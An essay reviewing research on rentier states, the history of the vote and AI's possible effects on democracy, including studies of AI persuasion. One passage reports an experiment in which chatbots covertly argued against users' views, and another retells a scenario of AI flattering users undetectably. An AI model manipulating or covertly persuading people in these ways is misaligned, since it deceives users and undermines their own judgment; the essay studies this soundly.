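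Political scientists call a country like this a rentier state because it lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work. Beblawi thought that citizens who pay virtually no tax demand far less of a say in government. But Gulf rulers still spent money on their citizens. In the early 1950s, the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Gulf governments later provided free schools and hospitals, and hired so many citizens that only socialist states had comparable numbers of officials.

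Oil may weaken people's influence without making them poorer. Brock Smith (2013) studied countries that discovered major resources after 1950. Income per head and education rose and infant deaths fell, but democratic institutions weakened.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its output, with its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, a typical difference between countries, was associated with a score 0.49 points lower. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower.

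Exports of food and other crops did no such harm. The theory of the rentier state predicts this, because farming employs many more people than oil does and most of the money goes to private growers. The harm was also smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. He saw no sign of harm in Norway, Britain or the United States, although oil never dominated the British or American economy as AI might.

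Oil could have this effect because low taxes and generous spending make people less inclined to demand a say in government, or because oil revenue pays for more police and soldiers. The link with taxes is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

The study's main weakness is that it compares countries that differ in much more than oil. A country with a weak government might develop little industry apart from oil and also remain a dictatorship, even if oil didn't cause the dictatorship. One solution is to compare each country with itself over time. When Ross does this, he finds that oil has no significant effect on democracy, a result he reports in a footnote.

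Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended this approach to data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

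Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They point out that comparing an oil state only with its own past can't show how it would have developed without oil. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized much more.

Andersen and Ross also argue that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about governments funded by oil. No country produced much oil per head before 1918, and a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits until the late 1960s. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy in any given year, before and after the change.

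| Period | Little or no oil | Oil worth over $100 per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without much oil would have a 56% chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with 29% for one with oil. For countries with over $500 of oil per person, the yearly chance was 0.74%, or about 15% over 22 years.

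The difference remains when Andersen and Ross compare each country with its own past as well as with other countries, but its size depends on when they date the change. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if they choose 1980, and by 4.7 points if they choose 1984. Even then, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores over time. They admit that they can't prove that government control of the profits caused the change. Oil prices soared in the same decade, so governments had much more money as well as more control.

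Their reply is convincing about the period since 1980, and Haber and Menaldo appear to be right about the period before it. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross says there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But this finding is about countries that were already dictatorships. Voters in today's democracies want to know whether they could lose their democracy, and Andersen and Ross cite several studies that find no average effect of oil on democracies.

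### Countries that were already democratic

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of countries that had no large oil discoveries and whose democracy scores had previously followed a similar path. On average, the oil countries ended up with democracy scores 8% lower than those of their comparison groups. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Gabon also avoided a decline, but it was going through political reform at the time.

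Drago and Laine rely on this study when they argue that democracies can avoid the curse. The support is fairly weak because it rests on two countries, and oil has never been more than a small part of India's economy. The study also measures change from the year when oil discoveries peaked, not from the first discovery. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers tighten control at that point because they expect less oil in future and want to keep what remains. A government funded by AI would not have this reason, because it would expect its income to keep growing.

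Larger studies have had similar results. Masi and Ricciuti report that the economist Kevin Tsui found in 2011 that bigger oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in dictatorships but had no such effect in democracies. That result is an average, though, and individual democracies with oil can still fail. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and over the next twenty years it became a dictatorship. Oil was one of the causes, because it paid for much of what Chávez did to stay in power.

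### Why Norway escaped

Norway depends on oil far more than India does but has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine quote the usual explanation from Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil, so the politicians who decided what to do with the oil money already had to answer to voters. It also had honest officials, reliable courts and newspapers that scrutinized the government.

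Norway's parliament created the country's oil fund in 1990. The finance ministry holds the fund on the public's behalf, and the central bank invests it entirely abroad. The government pays its oil income into the fund and can take money out only through a budget that parliament approves. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should spend no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now puts at 3% a year. Drago and Laine put the fund's value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, so 3% comes to about $9,000 per person each year.

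Most of the yearly budget therefore still comes from ordinary taxes, and the government needs its taxpayers more than its oil income suggests. But the guideline can't bind parliament, which exceeded 3% in 2020 during the pandemic. This flexibility is useful while parliament answers to voters, but the guideline would give the public little protection if parliament stopped doing so.

Like Norway, the democracies where leading AI companies are based had elections, courts and a free press before the money arrived, which seems to have mattered most in Norway's case. But Norwegians also kept nearly all their leverage after the discovery of oil, because they went on working, staffed the ministries, served in the army and belonged to strong trade unions. Norway shows that a good government can handle a huge windfall while it still needs its people. An AI economy might give a government such a windfall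 and also remove its need for them.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Dictators with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023, quoted in Drago and Laine) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither had changed rulers since the 1970s.

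| Child deaths per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Fall | 94% | 59% |
| Average for the region | 32 | 89 |

(Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea's figures as infant mortality. If they cover only the first year of life, its record is even worse than the table suggests.)

The comparison with Oman is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because Oman has exported oil since 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's large offshore fields began producing only in the 1990s. But after about fifteen years of oil wealth, children in Equatorial Guinea were more likely to die than children in the average sub-Saharan African country, although most countries in the region were far poorer. The president's small circle kept the money, and the state provided little apart from security.

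Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what the rulers feared. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Oman's sultans faced a left-wing rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. Sultan Qaboos, who took power in 1970, fought the rebels and also spent oil money on public services to make fewer people want to join them. Eibl and Hertog would expect a ruler with oil and no such threat to share the money with a few allies and keep the rest.

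Eibl and Hertog also tested this explanation on countries around the world and found that threats led to more welfare only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government. It makes sense that the rebels' goal matters, because a ruler can try to contain separatists in one region, while a movement that wants to replace him could find recruits anywhere. Rulers without oil may be unable to afford the same response.

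Oman shows that a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still build schools and hospitals to stay in power. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites make concessions to a majority because they fear it. But the sultan continued to make the important decisions, so Omanis got better services with very little say in the country's course.

Drago and Laine doubt that an AI state would follow Oman's example. They expect automated surveillance and weapons to remove the threat of rebellion, and they argue that a ruler who has bought off the public can return to repression later. The first objection is strong, because a ruler with nothing to fear would lose the motive that Eibl and Hertog identify. Oman's record counts against the second. The rebellion was over by 1976, but child mortality kept falling for more than thirty years. People who have come to expect welfare may become dangerous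 if they lose it. When Omanis protested in 2011, Qaboos quickly promised 50,000 new jobs, though he would have had less reason to do so with an army of machines.

### Would an AI economy be a rentier state?

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with oil states. They argue that Beblawi's theory applies only when a state's income comes mainly from abroad and the state needs few people to collect it. AI income would come from production at home, and the government would have to tax it from private owners, who could refuse to pay.

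Beblawi's definition has four parts. Rent, which is income from owning something scarce, must dominate the economy. A substantial part of it must come from abroad. Only a few people can be involved in generating it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The government must be its main recipient. Goldstein and Salib are right about the second part, since Beblawi calls foreign income crucial and writes that a domestic rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient".

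Beblawi's reason for saying so helps them much less. He argues that a domestic rent can't last unless the country also has a vigorous productive sector, and so a class of people who produce things. In 1987 it was safe to assume that production required people, but AI could provide a productive sector without them. Beblawi also says that a country living on foreign tourists is not a rentier state if most of its people take part in the work. He seems to care where the money comes from largely because it indicates whether a country needs its people to produce. In Restrepo's limit, where people's work adds almost nothing to total output, a country could earn all its income at home and still not need its people to produce.

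Some countries might meet the definition as written. If a small state rented land and sold electricity to foreign data centres, its income would come from abroad, few people would work to produce it, and the government would collect it as landlord. The United States would fit less closely, but its AI companies could earn a great deal from customers in other countries.

Goldstein and Salib have a better argument about who receives the income. If millions of people own AI, the government has to collect taxes from all of them. The history of oil gives this some support. Andersen and Ross find that oil did no harm to democracy when private companies held most of it, even though governments were taking about half the profits by the early 1960s. Andersen and Ross also cite a 2010 book by Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, which argues that oil does harm only when the state dominates the industry.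 But those private companies were mostly foreign and the sums were much smaller, so private ownership may not explain the lack of harm.

If only a few people own the AI, private ownership may not last. Beblawi expected a small group with this much economic power to seize political power, unless the rulers took its income first. Goldstein and Salib think voters could deal with a single dominant AI company by taking it over. That would make the government the direct owner of most of the country's income, as oil governments became in the 1970s. Norway owns much of its oil industry and has remained democratic, so a takeover needn't end in disaster. But unlike heavy taxation, it would remove the private taxpayers whom Goldstein and Salib count on to restrain the government.

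Drago and Laine point out that AI, unlike oil, could also replace soldiers and officials, and this is still the biggest difference between the two. Even the president of Equatorial Guinea has to keep his guards loyal, and Beblawi describes Gulf civil servants whose main duty was to be in their offices during working hours. They produced little, but the ruler gave them jobs because he valued their support. A ruler whose guards and clerks were machines might not need to buy anyone's support.

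Their other point, that AI won't run out, is less clearly a reason for pessimism. If Masi and Ricciuti are right that rulers become more repressive when they expect oil to decline, a permanent income would remove one cause of repression. That income would also make generosity cheaper for rulers every year.

### What would decide the outcome

The oil states suggest several features that would push an AI economy towards one outcome or the other.

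| Feature of the AI economy | More like Norway | More like Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Politics before the income arrives | Elections, courts and a free press already restrain the government | One ruler already controls the state |
| Who receives the income | Many private owners, or a fund that parliament controls | The ruler's circle |
| Who pays for the budget | Millions of taxpayers, while the state saves most of its AI income | A few companies, or the state's own AI |
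| Who runs the army and ministries | People, or machines that no single leader can command | Machines that obey the ruler |
| What the leader fears | Losing an election | Very little |

The first feature has the most evidence, and today's rich democracies already have it. The next two depend on decisions about ownership and tax that voters can still influence. There is almost no evidence on the fourth, because every oil state has needed human soldiers. It could matter more than the others, since a leader who alone commands the army can ignore a parliament and empty its fund.

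Kuwait may be the closest real case of citizens who can vote but have little economic leverage over their government. Its elected parliament dates from 1963. Its citizens pay no income tax, most of those with jobs work for the government, and foreigners do most of the work in private firms. Kuwaitis elected members who questioned ministers in public and forced some to resign, which counts against Beblawi's claim that untaxed citizens demand little. But Kuwait was never a full democracy, because the emir chooses the prime minister and can dissolve parliament. In May 2024 he dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis had no income tax to withhold in protest, and a strike would have put little pressure on the government because it hardly needed the work most of them did.

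## What the history of the vote shows about groups that lost economic weight

States have existed for about five thousand years, and until about two hundred years ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small Greek states came close to full democracy for a couple of centuries, then lost it as they expanded or came under larger powers. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel says he thinks the recent spread of democracy will probably be temporary too, partly because of automation.

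Part of Garfinkel's case doesn't depend on any theory of what causes democracy. Many social trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed. Witch trials, for example, took off in Europe soon after 1500 and had almost stopped by the early 1700s. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. Garfinkel estimates about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than do today.

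One reader replied that Garfinkel had not counted how many trends reverse, and that a figure nearer 50% would be safer until someone does. Garfinkel agreed that a database of historical trends would help. A crude calculation gives a number close to his. If we are equally likely to be living at any point in democracy's lifetime, a trend that has lasted 200 years has a 200/(200 + 1,000) chance of lasting another thousand, or about 17%, and a 67% chance of lasting another century. The long record is therefore a reason for doubt about the distant future, but it is much weaker evidence about the period in which AI might take over most work.

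Garfinkel also tries to explain why democracy spread when it did. He starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites share power when they fear revolt more than they fear voters, and argues that industrialization changed both fears. Landowners had good reason to fear democracy, because a majority could divide their estates among the people who farmed them. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, growing cities and mass armies made it more dangerous to refuse workers a share of power.

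Automation would undo most of this by ending the need for workers and soldiers. Owners would also have more to fear from voters, because a majority living on public payments could demand a large part of the owners' income without much risk to production.

Garfinkel warns that theories like this are very hard to confirm, and that this one leaves out culture and can't explain many historical cases. The five thousand years of dictatorship he describes also fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory, that rulers give rights to people they need. Peasants grew nearly all the food in those states and paid much of the tax, yet they almost never had a vote. If being needed were enough, democracy would have been common long before 1800.

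### Did fear of revolution win the vote?

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a government that gives way in time prevents the revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, count revolutions in other countries instead. They reason that an uprising abroad encourages radicals at home and frightens the government. France had a revolution in July 1830, and two years later Lord Grey's government widened the British franchise. Grey told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

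Aidt and Jensen followed 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938, controlling for income, education, urbanisation, war and lasting differences between countries. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform that year. If a country had a 3% chance of reform in an ordinary year, this would raise it to about 5%. Nearby revolutions had more effect than distant ones.

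These are correlations, and the spread of liberal ideas across Europe might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen controlled for the number of prominent liberal writers from each country, which barely changed the result. They also calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. This is fairly good evidence that fear of revolt helped spread the vote. Education and urbanisation mostly made no clear difference, which counts against Duvenaud's view that countries shared power because growth required educated citizens.

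Two of their other findings are discouraging for people in an automated economy. Governments in more unequal countries responded less to the same threat, and automation could make countries much more unequal. Several countries also took back the voting rights they had granted, including Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal between the world wars, even though they still needed workers in their factories and armies.

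Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, studied voting rules around the world since representative institutions began. He concludes that poorer people won the vote by fighting for it, while women gained it mainly because parties expected to benefit. He uses riots and strikes at home to measure the threat from people without the vote. These are weaker evidence about causes than revolutions abroad, because a slump could produce both unrest and reform. He also leaves out cases in which people lost the vote, so his study can't show whether a group keeps its rights after the threat has gone.

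The history of women's suffrage is more encouraging, because it suggests a group can gain the vote without threatening a revolution. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in 44% of the countries where women gained the vote, they did so gradually, after some men had it. Politicians who faced serious competition supported the change if they thought most women would vote for their party. Competition for office might similarly give parties a reason to defend the votes of people who no longer have economic leverage.

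*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers an explanation for the earlier reforms besides fear. It argues that elites share the vote when they can't pay for a valuable public project by themselves, and applies this to Britain's reform of 1832. A government with a large income from AI would be able to pay for such projects by itself.

In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every move to democracy since 1800 and found that rulers' deliberate choice could explain at most about a third. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened them. In 1988, for example, Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on his own rule and lost. If Treisman is right, democracy depended less on citizens' usefulness than Garfinkel's account suggests, so losing that usefulness might harm democracy less. But a ruler with good AI advisers might make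 fewer such mistakes.

### What happened when states stopped needing mass armies

Military technology made ordinary men much more useful to the state, then less useful again. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a large army that stayed in one place soon used up the local food, so no state could keep millions of soldiers in the field. A great power's wartime forces averaged about 180,000 in the eighteenth century and about 2.8 million in the twentieth.

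Onorato and colleagues find that the big increase in army size came after 1859, when France first used railways extensively in a war, not after the French Revolution. An extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. After about 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets precisely, the share of the population in uniform fell to roughly its level before railways.

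The evidence on railways is strong. Governments that expected a war tended to take control of their railways, but they did not usually build more track, so plans for a big army probably don't explain the size of the network. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because the link disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars. Their study explains the size of armies, so it can't establish that serving in them won anyone the vote.

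Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested that connection directly. They found 47 occasions when a government extended the vote to poorer men in countries where some men still lacked it. The table gives their estimate of the chance of such an extension in any one year, and the equivalent chance over four years.

| | Chance in one year | Chance over four years |
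|---|---|---|
| Conscription, at war | 11.9% | 40% |
| Conscription, at peace | 2.3% | 9% |
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 6% |

Ingesson and colleagues see this as a bargain in which the state gives the vote to men whose lives it puts at risk. They found no link between conscription and a broader move to democracy, even just after a war, when returning soldiers would be most dangerous to a government. This suggests that fairness, or the need for willing soldiers, mattered more than fear of soldiers in these cases. Przeworski found that the size of the army never mattered, but the two results are compatible, since soldiers in a large army at peace sacrifice much less.

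The wartime figure is rough because it is based on only 47 extensions of the vote, and one of the paper's examples is doubtful. The paper links Germany's adoption of votes for all men in 1871 to its war with France, but the North German Confederation had introduced the same rule in 1867, before that war began. Britain is a better example because it introduced conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1918.

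Voters kept these rights when conscription ended. Britain's last conscripts entered the army in 1960, and no British man lost his vote as a result. In the United States, many people argued during the Vietnam War that men old enough to be drafted were old enough to vote. The voting age fell to 18 in 1971. The draft ended two years later, and the voting age has stayed at 18 since. This is good evidence that a right can outlast the military need that helped create it. But the same people kept working and paying taxes, so they lost only one kind of leverage.

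### Black workers in the American South

Economic usefulness did not protect Black voters in the American South. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and white planters depended on Black workers to grow cotton. Southern states tried to keep these workers from leaving. Georgia, for instance, charged agents $500 for each county in which they recruited workers for other states.

Southern states took the vote away from Black citizens, although cotton growers needed Black labour just as much afterwards. Mississippi began in 1890 with a new constitution that required voters to pay a tax and pass a literacy test, and the other Southern states followed with similar rules. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900.

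Planters had a reason to control Black workers because they needed their labor. Black voters could elect sheriffs who treated them fairly and legislators who paid for their schools, and both would have made it harder to keep wages low. Duvenaud overlooks this motive for control in arguing that being needed protects people. Black workers had little leverage because debt, vagrancy laws and violence made it dangerous for them to strike or leave.

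Black Southerners lost the vote when planters depended heavily on their labor, and most regained it after that dependence had fallen. They regained it only after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which sent federal officials to register voters where local officials refused. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% by 1967. Machines were replacing cotton workers in the same period, picking less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by about 1970.

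Mechanisation may even have helped Black Southerners gain the vote, since planters had less reason to control workers they no longer wanted. But much of the pressure came from the civil rights movement's boycotts and mass protests, and from a federal government that could overrule the states. Millions of Black families had also moved north, where they could vote in federal elections. The case suggests that a group can gain rights as its economic value falls, if someone stronger than its local opponents is willing to enforce them.

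### People who live on public money

Besides Black Southerners, Americans who lost the vote included women in New Jersey and "dependent poor people", according to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of the historian Alexander Keyssar's work. Until 1918, Britain denied the vote to men who received poor relief. A common argument was that people who lived on other people's taxes should have no part in setting them. This is an uncomfortable precedent for an economy in which most people would live on public payments.

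When Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908, the law stated that drawing one would not disqualify anyone from voting. Pensioners are now among the most powerful groups of voters in rich democracies, although few of them do paid work. In the 2020 American election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the pensions themselves helped to create this power. As Social Security, the American public pension system, grew more generous, it gave older people more money and let them retire, which left them more time for politics. It also gave them a shared interest to defend and made them worth organising. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who relied on the payments most. When the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for early retirees in 1981,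 the Senate passed a resolution against the plan 96 to 0.

Campbell's account supports Goldstein and Salib's expectation that people who depend on public payments will vote to protect them. It also suggests that the design of the payments matters. Poor relief went to people whom other voters looked down on, and officials could refuse it. Social Security goes to nearly everyone who reaches a certain age, as a right they have paid for, so people can defend it without shame. A universal dividend from AI would probably have stronger defenders than a means-tested benefit.

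But pensioners have allies with leverage. In 1995, French railway workers stopped the trains for about three weeks, and the government dropped its plan to make public employees work longer for a full pension. Retirees could not have stopped the trains. If nobody's work were needed, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers to help them. Pensioners also use their power mostly to protect their income, which is a much smaller achievement than choosing a country's long-run direction.

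### How long the British landed class kept its veto

Millidge uses Britain's landed aristocracy as a warning that owners can lose their place in a growing economy. The aristocracy's political power lasted much longer than its economic importance. From the late 1870s, cheap grain from North America ruined many British farmers, and by 1894 wheat sold for less than half its 1870s price. Farming had supplied about a fifth of national income at mid-century, but well under a tenth by 1900.

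Landowners still filled the House of Lords, where seats passed from father to son and a majority could block any bill. In 1893 the Lords rejected a bill for Irish self-government by 419 votes to 41, although the elected House of Commons had passed it. Aidt and Jensen point out that elites in many countries kept a similar veto by controlling the upper house while letting more people vote for the lower one.

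Britain's House of Lords lost its veto after rejecting the 1909 budget, which included new taxes on land and high incomes. The government fought two elections over the dispute in 1910, and the king agreed to appoint enough new lords to outvote the old ones if necessary. Faced with this threat, the Lords accepted the Parliament Act of 1911 by 131 votes to 114. The act ended their veto over taxation and spending and let them delay most other bills for only about two years. Parliament shortened the delay in 1949, and most hereditary lords kept their seats until 1999.

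The landowners therefore kept a full veto for about thirty years after farming began its steep decline, and some formal power for about ninety years after that. Evidently, law and custom can protect a group long after its economic base has weakened. But the comparison overstates how secure ordinary voters would be, because many landowners also owned coal mines or city property and had relatives who were generals, judges and ministers. An electorate without work might have no such connections.

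The Lords also lost to a government that represented far more people than they did and could use a lawful procedure against them. An electorate in an automated economy might instead face the companies that owned the machines or a president who commanded them, and either could ignore the result of a vote without abolishing the right to vote.

No country has yet had an electorate made up entirely of people whose work it did not need. Pensioners live among workers, the lords governed a country full of workers, and Black Southerners found support in a federal government that depended on working voters. In all three cases, people whose work still mattered enforced the law. Former workers might well keep the vote for decades through law and habit, but we can't tell from past cases whether their votes would still have any effect once machines enforced the law.

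## Whether voters would still form their own views

If the machines carried out whatever a majority voted for, the citizens of the imagined country could stop data centres from spreading over farmland, provided most of them wanted to. But AI systems would make most of their news and entertainment and take part in many of their conversations. If the companies that owned the data centres also ran those systems, voters might only be choosing what the companies had encouraged them to want.

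People have always taken their political views from parents, priests, newspapers and parties. Democracy has never required voters to form their views alone, but it does require that they can come to reject what they hear. This is easier when they hear from many people who disagree with one another and have to live with the results.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving, because people copy some ideas, stories and habits more than others. Until now, ideas have survived only if people held them and passed them on, which has limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. The Shakers, a religious movement that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. The limit was always weak, since slavery lasted for thousands of years at other people's expense, but every culture needed living, working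 people.

Machines can write, translate and repeat an idea without having to live by it, so a movement that urged people to stop having children, or to hand every decision to AI, would no longer run short of writers. Davidson accepts this part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agreeing that groups promoting a very anti-human ideology would no longer lose out to competitors because of the harm they do themselves.

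But Davidson expects people to reject such ideas. People have a strong instinct to stay alive, and if they own most of the wealth, they decide which films, companions and news services make money. He also argues that people whose AI exploits them will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish.

A commenter on his post adds that groups on humanity's side might not need much money. Voltaire's attacks on privilege found readers at the French court partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. Advanced AI would make wit easy to produce, so even if these groups paid for only 1% of what people read and watched, their share might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the message they preferred.

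Kulveit replies that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is the anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan for small payments, that influence what the American right talks about online. Some of the people they influence are millions of times richer than those who run them. Duvenaud adds that the owners of an AI system may not care what it spreads. Shareholders in a clickbait company want the profits, regardless of what the clickbait does to readers.

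Davidson's objection is strongest where people can see the harm, as when someone neglects their children for a chatbot. It is weaker if culture slowly changes what people count as flourishing, because they would then copy whoever had changed the most. In Davidson's own story of how people could lose control, for example, companies sell AI that flatters its users in ways they find increasingly hard to notice. Some providers still offer truthful AI, but their rivals deny that it is any more truthful. Consumer demand gives no protection because the customers are getting what they ask for. Still, Kulveit's reply shows only that people's choices as consumers might not prevent culture from turning against them, not that it will.

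### How far a conversation can move someone

AI is already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

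The table gives the average shift in points, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

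The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This may be a bigger problem for democracy than the size of the shifts, because voters who can't recognise false claims have little protection against them.

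AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In the fourth experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports similar experiments in which AI persuaded people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

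When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved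 opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring about a companion that someone talks to every evening than about an assistant that waits for the user to raise a subject, because the companion could raise it first.

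In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving would be useful to campaigns but would not transform them.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit this view. Spending on AI-made political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of the money supported Republicans, yet the Democrats won easily. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) concludes that AI's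 persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world. But nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a shift of a point or two would be hard to see in a landslide. The advertisements also couldn't reply to people, as the chatbots in the experiments could.

People who try to persuade voters today get little of their attention, because voters spend most of their time on other things. In a country where AI made the news, wrote the films and kept people company, AI would already have voters' attention.

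### Small effects over many years

The covert chatbot moved opinion by 1 point in eight weeks. At that rate, with no fading, it would move opinion by 65 points in ten years. But in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of AI's effect remained after ten months. If each point faded that quickly, the total would level off at between 3 and 4 points. A 65-point shift would transform a country's politics, while a shift of 3 or 4 points would matter only in close elections. An eight-week experiment is too short to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

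Experiments also leave the rest of society unchanged. A participant whose chatbot argues against a tax still has friends, colleagues and newspapers that the experiment hasn't influenced, and these may weaken the chatbot's effect. If everyone's chatbot leaned the same way, friends and colleagues would reinforce the effect instead, and researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

The experiments measure opinions about policies, but most people's deeper values probably change in other ways. From the late 1960s, the Globo television network spread across Brazil with soap operas whose heroines mostly had one child or none. Women in areas that received Globo then had fewer children than similar women elsewhere, although the programmes contained stories rather than arguments for small families. Many of these women were probably glad of the change, so calling it a loss of control would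 be odd. But Brazilian voters never decided on it, and a study that measured opinions for eight weeks would have missed it.

Davidson doubts that AI would change culture radically. He points out that big cultural changes often happen because an older generation dies, and people may soon live much longer. Duvenaud answers that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the people who make the culture. He expects the same to happen to nearly everyone once machines do the work.

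### Asking a machine how to vote

Voters may also ask AI for political advice, and some would benefit. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. For a slim majority, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for in 2025. In just over 10% of cases, its advice risked a worse match. People with little education or interest in politics gained the most, and existing voting-advice websites mostly fail to reach them.

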